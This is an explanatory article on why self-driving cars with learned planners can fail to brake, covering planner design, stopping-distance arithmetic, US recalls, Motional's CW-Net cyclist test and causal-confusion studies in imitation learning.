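# Missed Braking by Learned Decision-Making in Self-Driving Vehicles

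## How a self-driving system decides whether to brake

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck in which software steers, accelerates and brakes for part or all of a journey. Many times a second, a computer plans a path and speed for the next few seconds, and it applies the vehicle's ordinary brakes when the plan includes slowing down. Missed braking occurs when the vehicle needs to brake to avoid a collision or a traffic violation but does not, or brakes too late or too weakly. The opposite error, braking with no real hazard ahead, is false braking, which drivers often call phantom braking.

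For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rules that chose a vehicle's speed from a description of the road. In a growing number of vehicles, a neural network now makes that choice. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), which favours the change, places the turning point in 2024 and 2025. Such a network can fail to brake when it should, even if every sensor and brake works as designed. Engineers can't find the mistake by reading the code, because no line of code contains it.

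### From sensor to brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h down a city street, and a pedestrian on the pavement is walking towards the kerb. The traditional design splits driving into a chain of separate programs, and a decision to brake for her passes through four of them.

The first step is perception, in which neural networks turn raw readings from cameras, radar and, on many vehicles, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that represents each road user as a type, a box with a direction, and a speed, alongside a map of lanes, crossings, traffic lights and speed limits. Later programs receive a few numbers describing a pedestrian, never the camera image.

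Prediction estimates where a pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Phan-Minh and colleagues used a simple rule, which assumes that she keeps her present speed and direction. If she is 3 m from the car's path and walking toward it at 1.4 m/s, the rule predicts that she will reach it in about two seconds. If she has paused at the kerb, the rule predicts that she will stay there indefinitely, and nothing in the prediction requires the car to slow.

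The planner uses the objects, the predictions, the map and the route to produce a trajectory, which is a planned path with a speed at each moment. The car brakes when the trajectory has it moving slower soon than it is moving now. The planner has no separate yes-or-no step for braking.

The last step, control, converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. Then the whole chain runs again. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's system runs 36 cycles a second. At 50 km/h a car covers about 39 cm per cycle, so a single bad decision does little harm. When a car fails to stop, the system has usually decided to keep going for many cycles in a row.

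### Hand-written and learned planners

In a rule-based planner, people write the rules for what the car should do. A widely used example is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 that computes a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. When the gap is short and closing fast, the computed acceleration is negative and the car brakes. An engineer can work through the calculation to see why the car did or did not brake.

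More elaborate rule-based planners compare many possible trajectories by scoring each one, with penalties that developers set for faults such as passing too close, braking harshly or making slow progress. Phan-Minh and colleagues call tuning these scores painstaking, because an improvement in one area often makes the driving worse in another. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second problem, which the industry calls the long tail. Traffic produces an effectively unlimited variety of rare situations, and nobody can write a rule for each.

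A learned planner can keep the candidate trajectories and replace only the scoring. DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh and colleagues built at the self-driving company Motional, works this way. A hand-written generator lays out 50 to 150 trajectories in a typical scene, ranging from a hard brake at 5 m/s² to a moderate acceleration of 1.5 m/s². A hand-written filter can discard the ones that fail a basic collision check. A network with about 88,700 adjustable numbers gives each of the rest a score, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, give the same rule for a related Motional planner. In symbols:

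chosen trajectory = τᵢ, where i is the candidate with the largest rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the score of candidate trajectory τᵢ, and it is higher when the trajectory is closer to what a human would drive in that situation.

The scoring step picks the candidate with the highest score. It compares candidates only with one another and has no level of danger at which the car must stop. If holding the current speed scores 2.01 and braking hard scores 2.00, the car holds its speed, just as it would if the gap were large.

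The DriveIRL network scores each candidate from quantities computed by other software rather than from images. These include the time to collision, the distance and relative speed of the road user ahead, the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the speed limit. A learned scorer can use only the inputs its designers chose, long before the car meets a hazard. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed these inputs one at a time and tested the resulting planners in simulation on 1,000 recorded traffic scenarios. Without time to collision, the planner's collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.055.

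In another 3,000 scenarios, the learned scorer without its filter had a collision rate of 0.003, compared with 0.005 for the Intelligent Driver Model. This small difference is hard to interpret because the other vehicles in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. The gain in similarity to human driving was clearer, as the learned planner deviated from the human driver's recorded trajectory about half as much as the Intelligent Driver Model did.

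An end-to-end system uses one network, or a chain of networks trained together, to turn sensor data directly into a trajectory or into steering and acceleration. Training uses the error in the final output to adjust every part of the system, including the layers that process camera images. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains why engineers want this. When teams build the stages separately, perception may improve on detection scores that have little bearing on planning, and prediction may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

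The survey also warns that people now use "end-to-end" too broadly. Many systems keep recognisable stages and are called end-to-end because training ties those stages to the final driving behaviour. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that others skip the intermediate steps of detection and prediction.

However, such a system is hard to inspect, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) ranks among the main difficulties. An investigator can check the list of objects produced by a chain of separate programs to see whether the pedestrian was on it, but there may be no clear answer when a network never produces a list.

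### How a network learns to drive

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. For each recorded scene, the training procedure compares the network's action with the human's and makes small adjustments to the network to reduce the difference. This produces smooth everyday driving, which makes up most of the recordings, but the recordings contain few emergency stops. Phan-Minh and colleagues also describe how a small error can put the car in a position slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next error is larger. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the car meets in use. Imitation can also produce causal confusion, in which the network learns to act on a signal that merely accompanies braking in the data.

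Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of recordings but learns a score instead of an action. It assumes that the human driver was picking the best trajectory by some unstated standard, and it looks for the standard that best explains the picks. DriveIRL assigns the human's trajectory τ* the probability

P(τ*) = exp r(τ*) / Σ exp r(τ)

where the sum runs over all the candidates, and training adjusts the network to make this probability larger. Say there are three candidates, and the network scores a hard brake at 1, a gentle brake at 2 and holding speed at 0.5. The gentle brake then has a probability of 0.63 and the hard brake 0.23. If the human in the recording braked hard, training pushes the score of the hard brake up and the other two down.

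Easy scenes far outnumber difficult ones, so Phan-Minh and colleagues also multiplied each scene's contribution by (1 − P)². A scene that the network already gets right with P = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one with P = 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. Otherwise, thousands of uneventful scenes could outweigh the few in which a driver had to stop.

Reinforcement learning can train a driving network without human examples. The network drives, usually in a simulator, and receives rewards for things like progress and comfort and penalties for things like collisions. Training then strengthens the choices that led to higher totals. In 2022, Phan-Minh and colleagues described its use on real cars as rare because traffic is hard to simulate and good driving is hard to express as a reward. In 2026, Nebot and Berrio Perez described it as a common second stage after imitation learning, useful because a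 simulator can generate as many dangerous cut-ins and straying pedestrians as engineers want. Both difficulties remain. The size of the collision penalty relative to the reward for progress influences how readily the car slows down, and a network trained in a simulator where pedestrians always behave well does not learn how to respond when they don't.

### Where braking can be lost

A car that should have stopped for the pedestrian may have gone wrong in any of these places:

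- Perception does not detect her, or detects her too late.
- Prediction gets her motion wrong. She is on the list of objects, but her predicted path stays on the pavement.
- The planner has her position and a fair prediction, and still selects a trajectory that does not stop.
- The planner selects a stop, and something after it delays the braking command, caps its strength or overrules it.

Only some of these steps are learned decisions. A neural network normally handles detection, but it estimates what is in the scene, not what the car should do. Prediction may be learned or, as in DriveIRL, hand-written. Selecting the trajectory is, strictly speaking, the decision to brake, and it is learned only if the planner is. Ordinary software typically applies delays and caps to the braking command before it reaches the brakes, using limits that engineers chose, often to spare passengers harsh stops.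 In an end-to-end system, one network may combine detection, prediction and selection, so an observer can tell that the output was wrong but not which step caused the error.

A mechanical brake fault does not count as a failure of learned decision-making. When a brake line leaks, the software commands a stop, but the car fails to carry it out. Retraining the network would not help because the fault is in the brakes.

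### What a second costs

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts, the stretch it covers before the brakes bite and the stretch it covers while they slow it:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s, a delay of half a second uses up 6.9 m. Braking at 6 m/s², a firm stop on a dry road, takes another 16.1 m. The car stops in about 23 m.

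If the planner takes one second longer to select a stop, the car hits an obstacle 23 m away that it would otherwise have stopped before reaching. The car travels 20.8 m before the brakes take effect, which leaves 2.2 m for braking. Its speed on impact is the square root of v² − 2a × 2.2, or 12.9 m/s (about 46 km/h), which is nearly its full speed.

Shorter delays also lead to a collision, at about 23 km/h after a quarter of a second and about 33 km/h after half a second. The impact speeds are this high because a car under steady braking loses most of its speed in the last few metres, and a late start takes those metres away. Braking on time but at half the strength, 3 m/s², ends in an impact at about 35 km/h. A case can therefore count as missed braking even if the planner selected a slower trajectory and the log recorded that the car "braked".

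### Who else can stop the car

Whether a failure to brake ends in a crash depends partly on who or what else can brake. The engineering body SAE sorts automation into levels, and two of them matter most here. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, while a human must watch and take over when necessary. A Level 4 driverless system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and nobody needs to be ready to intervene.

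Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a growing class of supervised systems, which they label "L2++", that can do nearly all of the driving on city streets while the driver supervises. The safety of such a car, they argue, depends on both the network and the human's ability to monitor it and step in. The supervisor has to notice the hazard and then notice that the car is not going to brake for it. This is hard to do in time to stop, because for the first half-second a car that is about to brake looks the same as one that is not.

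Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function, common on cars with no self-driving features. It uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. It is designed to brake late, because a system that braked earlier would often brake for hazards the driver was about to deal with.

Automatic emergency braking can fail as a backup. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that a US standard issued in 2024 requires new cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the regulator cited tests in which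 current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light.

False braking is also dangerous, because a vehicle behind may hit the one that stops. Truck drivers have told US regulators of emergency brakes that came on for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a bend, according to Land Line, in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. One federal investigation, opened in May 2023, involved 18 complaints of false activation on certain Freightliner trucks, and some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Designers therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to set a higher threshold for braking, but with the same sensors and software, a higher threshold means more missed stops.

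### Investigations and recalls

Much of the public evidence on missed braking comes from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes in depth but can only recommend changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can require a recall.

A recall is based on a defect, which the law defines broadly. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for car owners, describes a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. Its examples include steering parts that break and accelerators that stick, but the definition is not limited to mechanical parts. In 2016, NHTSA issued guidance on how its enforcement powers apply to automated technologies, including fully self-driving vehicles.

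The process usually starts with complaints, crash reports or data from the manufacturer. If these suggest a pattern, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, which it aims to finish within eight months, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. A deeper engineering analysis has a target of 18 months. During an investigation, the manufacturer hands over records and can present its view of the alleged defect. If agency experts conclude that a defect exists, they ask for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can order one, but the manufacturer can challenge the order in court, where the agency bears the burden of proof. The process seldom goes that far, and manufacturers begin most recalls before the agency is involved. NHTSA can also open a recall query, with an eight-month target, when it doubts that an earlier recall solved the problem.

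For a self-driving system, the remedy is usually new software, which the car often receives over a wireless connection without having to be taken in. This is still legally a recall, because the manufacturer has formally notified the agency of a safety defect and owes the owner a free repair.

Public records seldom show whether a given decision was learned. A recall establishes that a group of vehicles behaved in a way that posed an unreasonable risk, but it need not establish why. The legal test concerns how the vehicle performs, so a manufacturer can describe a fault as "software", send out a new version and satisfy the law without disclosing whether a neural network or a hand-written rule kept the car moving. NHTSA also removes confidential business information from investigation files before it publishes them, and companies typically treat the workings of a planner as confidential.

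An account of why a car failed to brake has to include the evidence for the cause it gives. Developers who replay their planner's output can tell which trajectory it selected. An accident investigator with the vehicle's logs can often tell what the system had detected and when. Someone with only a video of the crash can tell that the car did not brake, but can only guess at what happened in its network.

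## Motional's road tests: a learned planner that did not take account of a cyclist

In road tests by MIT and Motional, a self-driving car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, although its learned planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the rider. The researchers could tell this because they had access to the planner, which outside investigators rarely have. Kenny and colleagues released a preprint of the study in 2024 and published the final version in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

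The planner was a version of DriveIRL, Motional's system for scoring candidate trajectories, and had learned from 80 hours of human driving. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the study's two senior authors, describes it as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps" and notes that an experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel (Tomov, 2026, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*).

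A planner like this outputs a trajectory and a score, but neither shows why it chose that trajectory. The researchers therefore rebuilt the last part of the network so that its choices would depend on factors a person could name.

### Named concepts inside the planner

In an ordinary scoring network, the early layers turn the inputs into a list of internal numbers, and the final layer turns that list into a score:

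rᵢ = f(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the list of internal numbers for candidate trajectory i, and rᵢ is its score. Training determines what affects the internal numbers, which usually don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, replaces the final scoring layer with two steps:

cᵢ = q(hᵢ), then rᵢ = g(cᵢ)

The first step, q, converts the internal numbers into a short list of probabilities, cᵢ, one for each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second step, g, calculates the score from those probabilities alone. A screen in the car shows the probabilities next to the planned trajectory while the car is moving.

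The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding the concepts would not change how the car drove. Tomov reports that driving performance differed by less than 1% in benchmark tests.

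Kenny and colleagues call the resulting explanations causally faithful, because the concept values shown on the screen are the same numbers that produce the score. If an engineer forced the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero, the scores would change by an amount the engineer could calculate. Two situations with identical concept values would get identical scores, even if they looked very different.

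Many other methods explain a network's decision only after it has been made, using a second procedure to estimate which parts of the input contributed to it. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* points out that this estimate can be plausible but wrong. Tomov makes a similar criticism of systems that describe a car's decisions in ordinary sentences.

However, the guarantee covers only the planner's score. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. This is true when the planner chooses to brake, but other software can also brake the car, as it did in the cyclist test.

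### The cyclist test

In a test on a private track, the car drove towards a cyclist and consistently stopped. The safety driver assumed that it was stopping for the cyclist. But the probability of "close to cyclist" on the screen stayed below 1%, even with the cyclist in plain view. Tomov reports that the driver noticed this and became more cautious around the cyclist.

At that point the low reading was only a reason for suspicion, because the concept might have been badly trained or the cyclist might have been affecting the score through another concept. The researchers' later analysis showed that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and was choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision. Built-in safety rules outside the network rejected those trajectories and stopped the car. According to MIT News, this emergency braking began when the car got too close.

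MIT News also describes the model as not properly configured to detect the cyclist, which could suggest that the sensors or the perception software failed. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains the *Nature* paper more clearly. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive cyclists as an input.

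The fault therefore came from the network's inputs, which gave it no usable information about the cyclist, so it could not assess the danger. If none of DriveIRL's inputs, such as the time to collision, covers cyclists, a road with only a cyclist on it gives the network the same numbers as an empty road. Human drivers keep going on an empty road, so a planner trained to drive like them gives its highest scores to trajectories that keep going.

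More training data would not have fixed this. If the engineers had added thousands of recordings of people braking for cyclists, the inputs would still have left out the cyclists, so the people would have appeared to brake for no reason. Training on those recordings might have made the planner slightly more likely to brake on empty roads, but it could not have taught the planner to brake for cyclists. The engineers would have had to add cyclists to the inputs and then retrain.

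The same gap probably explains the reading of less than 1%. CW-Net works out its concepts from the planner's internal numbers, so it cannot recover information that never reached them. When a classifier has no evidence about something, it tends to output a probability close to how often that thing occurs in its training data, and scenes close to a cyclist are presumably rare. This explanation fits the preprint's results, in which the bicycle concept has an F1 score of 0.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The classifier therefore recognised almost none of the bicycle scenes in the evaluation data.

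This result makes the road test seem a slightly weaker demonstration of CW-Net. An engineer who saw a score of zero for bicycles could have suspected the gap before anyone drove towards a cyclist. The result also means that the screen would probably have shown a similar number with no cyclist present. The driver could recognise the number as a warning only by seeing the cyclist through the windscreen and noticing that the number did not match.

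### Why the stops hid the fault

The safety driver's assumption was reasonable, and watching more stops would not have corrected it. There were two possible explanations. Either the planner was stopping for the cyclist, or it was ignoring the cyclist and the safety rules were stopping the car. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after n stops:

odds after n stops = odds before × (P(stop | planner responds) / P(stop | planner ignores))ⁿ

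If the safety rules work reliably, the car stops nearly every time under both explanations. The fraction in brackets is then about 1, and it stays there however many times the driver multiplies it by itself. A hundred safe stops would be good evidence that the car as a whole stops for cyclists on that track, but almost no evidence that the planner does.

The timing of the braking could have been a better clue. A planner that has taken account of a cyclist can brake early and gently, whereas an emergency rule brakes late and hard. From 30 km/h, a car needs about 17 m to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s², and about 6 m at 6 m/s². But a driver who already believes the car has recognised the cyclist may mistake a late stop for an ordinary one, particularly at low speed.

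The hidden fault left the car with less protection than it appeared to have. In an invented example, a working planner and a separate set of safety rules each fail to stop for one cyclist in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated. Both would fail together for about one cyclist in a million. If the planner ignores every cyclist, only the safety rules are left, and the car hits one in 1,000. The risk is then about a thousand times higher, even though the car's everyday behaviour may not change.

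### Two cases of stopping without need

The planner also stopped the car when it should have kept going. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The screen showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was stopped ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

Removing the cone was a proper experiment because it changed only the suspected cause, and the result ruled out the driver's explanation. The concept reading then gave a better one: the planner was scoring trajectories as if a vehicle were blocking the road. The reason it did so is less certain. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a vehicle based on its past training data, which is plausible, but the cone test does not show it. To find out, the researchers would have had to identify what in the scene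 or the training data produced the high value.

In the other test, the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area. Centrum.cz reports that the screen showed a raised value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver changed the car's position relative to the parked vehicles, the value fell and the car drove on. This is good evidence that the parked vehicles caused the stops, but it is not conclusive, since moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else nearby. According to the preprint, this test used a variant of CW-Net whose explanations may be less faithful than those of the main design.

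Both of these errors were obvious from the driver's seat, while the more dangerous error with the cyclist was not. An emergency rule can brake when the planner fails to, but it does not make the car go when the planner stops unnecessarily. People therefore notice false braking and complain about it, while the emergency stop can hide missed braking. A test team that judges its planner only by the car's movements will tend to find false braking and overlook missed braking.

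### Whether the concepts help people predict the car

A few incidents with a trained safety driver cannot show whether CW-Net would help other people, so the researchers also ran online studies. According to The Rundown, the *Nature* version includes two. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. The other compared the concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, and included 99 people who had passed attention checks. The 2024 preprint had reported an online study with 120 participants.

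The comparison with speed and steering makes the second study more convincing. Any extra information might make people watch a recording more closely, and a comparison with a blank screen could not have separated that effect from the value of the concepts. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. Centrum.cz reports that the benefit was largest where the car's behaviour went against people's first intuition. The safety driver faced this situation with the cone and the cyclist.

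The studies measured prediction, and nobody has shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. In the 99-person study, participants watched recordings made on public roads while a human drove the car. They had no control of the car. MIT News suggests that a driver who knew about the cyclist fault could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner. To do so, the driver has to read the number, understand what it implies and act before the car gets too close. At 30 km/h, the car travels 17 m in the two seconds a driver might take to read and understand the number.

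The researchers recognise this difficulty. According to The Rundown, their project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner in a limited number of scenarios. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production version would have to avoid distracting them.

### How accurate the labels are

An explanation can correctly show why the planner acted and still be wrong about the road. For example, when the planner reacted to the imaginary stopped vehicle, it really was acting on a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle". Someone reading the screen therefore needs to know how often the labels are correct.

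In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues reported that the classifier often misjudged whether concepts were present. It was right in 54% of all its judgments, present or absent (accuracy). When it judged a concept present, it was right 23% of the time (precision), and it found 77% of the concepts that were really present (recall).

These figures would result, for example, if the concept were present in 164 of 1,000 judgments, and the classifier found it in 126 of those, missed it in 38, and also reported it 422 times when it was absent. More than three quarters of the classifier's 548 reports would then be false. A classifier that always answered "absent" would be 84% accurate on the same data but useless as an explanation.

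MIT News describes CW-Net's explanations as accurate. They may accurately describe the planner's calculation, since the concepts determine the score, but the preprint's figures do not support the claim that they accurately describe the scene. The Rundown reports that the validation results published with the *Nature* version also contain errors in concept classification.

The planner could rely on labels this unreliable and still drive almost as well as the original, probably because the score depends on the exact probabilities and not on whether each label is right. The number called "close to another vehicle" might be too high in most scenes and still rise and fall in a way that helps to rank trajectories. It might also carry information about things its name does not cover. The calculation would still be causally faithful in the researchers' sense, but the name would not fully describe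 what the planner was responding to.

The three tests are still valid because none of them relied on the labels alone. The researchers removed the cone, the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles, and the later analysis covered the planner's inputs and the trajectories it chose near the cyclist. These checks provided most of the evidence, after the concept readings had suggested where to look.

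The results also come from a single planner, an early experimental version that Motional knew had gaps. The missing cyclist input is therefore weak evidence about the planners in Motional's current robotaxis, and even weaker evidence about those of other companies. Many of the authors work for Motional, including its chief executive, so the company has an interest in how the method is received. But the study reports a serious fault in the company's own software, and few companies publish such faults in this much detail.

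Engineers can find a fault like the one with the cyclist more simply, without named concepts, if the car records every trajectory the planner chooses and every time the safety rules reject one. Repeated rejections near cyclists would show that the planner was not stopping for them. Concepts become more useful when engineers need to know why the planner made its choice, or when that choice goes straight to the controls with nothing to overrule it.

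## The brake-light experiments: how imitation can teach a network not to brake

Motional's planner ignored a cyclist because the cyclist was missing from its inputs. A network can also fail to brake because it receives an extra input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive by copying a human driver. Both receive an image of the road ahead, but one network's image also includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

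In the recordings, the light is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking, so the network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so this network never starts braking. The other network's input doesn't include the light, so it learns to respond to the pedestrian in the road, and it drives well.

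This is causal confusion, because the network treats an effect of braking as its cause. The two cars are a hypothetical example, and de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on video games and simple simulated machines.

### Right in 99.8% of frames

A hypothetical recording shows why training doesn't correct the error. A camera takes 10 frames a second for 100 seconds, or 1,000 frames in total. A pedestrian steps out, and the driver brakes from frame 601 through frame 650 and then drives on. A network that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong at frame 601, when braking starts, and at frame 651, the first frame after it ends. It is right in the other 998 frames, or 99.8%.

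During training, the previous action is always the human's, but when the network drives, it is the network's own. The network sets off without braking, repeats that choice in every frame and hits the pedestrian.

Suppose another network does respond to the pedestrian, but starts braking half a second before the human did and releases the brake half a second after the human did. It disagrees with the human in 10 frames.

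| Frames counted | Repeats the previous action | Responds to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 frames | 99.8% right | 99.0% right |
| The 50 frames with braking | 98% right | 100% right |
| The first frame of braking | 0% right | 100% right |

Training that minimises the average error over all frames selects the network that never brakes. Extra recordings of stops would help less than one might expect, because each stop like this one adds 49 braking frames that reward copying and only one that penalises it. To find the fault, engineers have to score the first frame of braking separately or test the network by letting it drive.

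The brake light misleads a network in the same way, because it reveals the previous action. If the light appears in the image one frame after the driver presses the pedal, it is on from frame 602 to frame 651, and the driver is braking in 49 of those 50 frames. The probability of braking when the light is on is therefore 0.98. Now suppose that someone switches the light on by hand at random moments. The driver takes no notice and still brakes only when the pedestrian is in the way, which is 5% of the time:

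P(brake | do(light on)) = Σ P(brake | light on, z) P(z) = 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.05

Here z is whether the pedestrian is in the way, the sum runs over both possibilities, and "do" means that someone has set the light instead of observing it. Imitation learning gives 0.98 because the recordings contain only observations. The pedestrian is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the brake-light case in these terms and calls it the latching problem.

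### How small errors grow

Even a network that doesn't copy makes small errors, and they matter more when it drives than when engineers test it on recordings. Suppose that in each frame it has a small probability ε of making an error it cannot recover from. In a test on a recording of T frames, each frame starts from the human driver's position, so errors don't carry over and the expected number of wrong frames is εT. When the network drives, an error also makes all the later frames wrong, which is half the journey on average, so the expected number is about εT²/2. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, that is 0.1 wrong frames in the test and about 50 when the network drives.

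Real networks recover from many of their errors, so this calculation overstates the growth. But late braking is hard to recover from. A car still moving at 50 km/h a second after it should have braked is closer to the pedestrian than careful drivers usually get at that speed, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do next. They do contain thousands of frames of a car moving at 50 km/h, and the driver keeps going in nearly all of them.

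### More input, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested for causal confusion on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a simulated car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two networks of identical design on the same demonstrations. One network also received the demonstrator's previous action, which stood in for the brake light, as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a digit drawn on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the extra number or, in the Atari games, the unaltered screen.

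Both networks predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on examples held back from training. When the networks acted on their own, the one without the previous action as an input came close to the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The network with that input needed many more demonstrations to match it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the previous action predicted the demonstrator better than the other network did but played the game worse.

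This is surprising because engineers usually expect an extra input to help or, at worst, make no difference. The closest evidence from driving came from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, whose figures de Haan and colleagues reproduced. Wang's team trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with and without a record of the car's past positions. The network with the record was better at predicting driving data held out from training. When driving in the game, however, it covered 54% of the other network's distance, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, and the comparison doesn't show what the network used the record for. The result fits causal confusion but is weaker evidence than the five tasks, where de Haan and colleagues added the misleading input themselves.

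### Finding the right inputs by intervention

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to try out policies that ignore some of the inputs. If a network can use or ignore each of n inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a car with three inputs, such as the distance to the pedestrian, its own speed and the brake light, has eight. The researchers trained one network to work with any combination by blanking out a random set of inputs at each training step.

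They then let the network act with different combinations of inputs, recorded the total reward from each run, and used linear regression to estimate how much each input raised or lowered the reward. In the car example, runs that used the brake light would tend to end in a collision, so the light would get a low weight and be dropped from the inputs. On MountainCar and Hopper, this procedure picked out the correct inputs and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. Generative adversarial imitation learning, an alternative method, needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper.

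In another version, an expert gave the correct action in the situations where the combinations disagreed most. This version worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

The method would be hard to use on a road car because the most informative runs are those in which the car fails to brake, so engineers would have to do them in a simulator. The method also needs inputs that separate cleanly into causes and distractions, and the pixels of a camera image don't separate that way. For the Atari games, another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. De Haan and colleagues acknowledged that they had validated the method only in fairly simple, synthetic settings.

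### Copycat robots

Covering the brake light would not hide the previous action from a network that receives video, because two consecutive frames show whether the car is slowing down. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies this form of causal confusion and calls it the copycat problem. Its example is a car waiting at a red light. A network that copies the previous action is wrong only when the driver sets off on green, but on the road it would wait forever.

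The researchers used six simulated robots and withheld the robots' velocities. A network therefore needed two consecutive observations to work out how its robot was moving, and those observations also revealed the previous action. For all six robots, the network's actions were easier to predict from earlier actions than the demonstrator's were, as they would be if the networks were copying their previous actions. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.00107 for the network and 0.00860 for the demonstrator. Some networks controlling Half-Cheetah, a running robot, never got it moving.

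To stop the copying, Wen and colleagues added an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the first network's internal numbers. Training penalises the first network when the adversary succeeds. Because consecutive actions are usually similar, removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the next one. The adversary therefore also receives the next action, so the penalty applies only to information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. This method, combined with a limit on how much information the first network passes on internally, raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. The demonstrators scored 1,780 and 2,428.

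On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the information limit had about ten times the error of ordinary imitation when predicting the demonstrator's next action, yet it earned more than twice the reward. A developer who chose between the two by prediction error would have picked ordinary imitation, even though it performed worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried the intervention method of de Haan and colleagues, which scored 145 on Hopper, below ordinary imitation. They believe it failed because the previous action was no longer a separate input that the method could switch off. Their own method did not yet bring a significant improvement when the input was images, which is what a car's cameras provide.

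### The inertia problem

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports causal confusion in simulated traffic. The researchers trained networks on recordings of a software expert driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left". In the recordings, a car that has stopped at a red light nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. The networks learned to associate low speed with staying stopped, so they stopped too often and had trouble setting off again. The paper calls this the inertia problem.

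In their test, NoCrash, the car drove each of 25 routes on empty roads, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A run succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a collision above a set severity. It counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of inertia failures rose with more data, and in most conditions the networks trained on only 10 hours did best. This fits the arithmetic of the invented recording, since extra hours of ordinary driving mostly add frames in which repeating the last action is correct.

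As a remedy, the researchers also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This encouraged it to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights and free space ahead, and to rely less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town and new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

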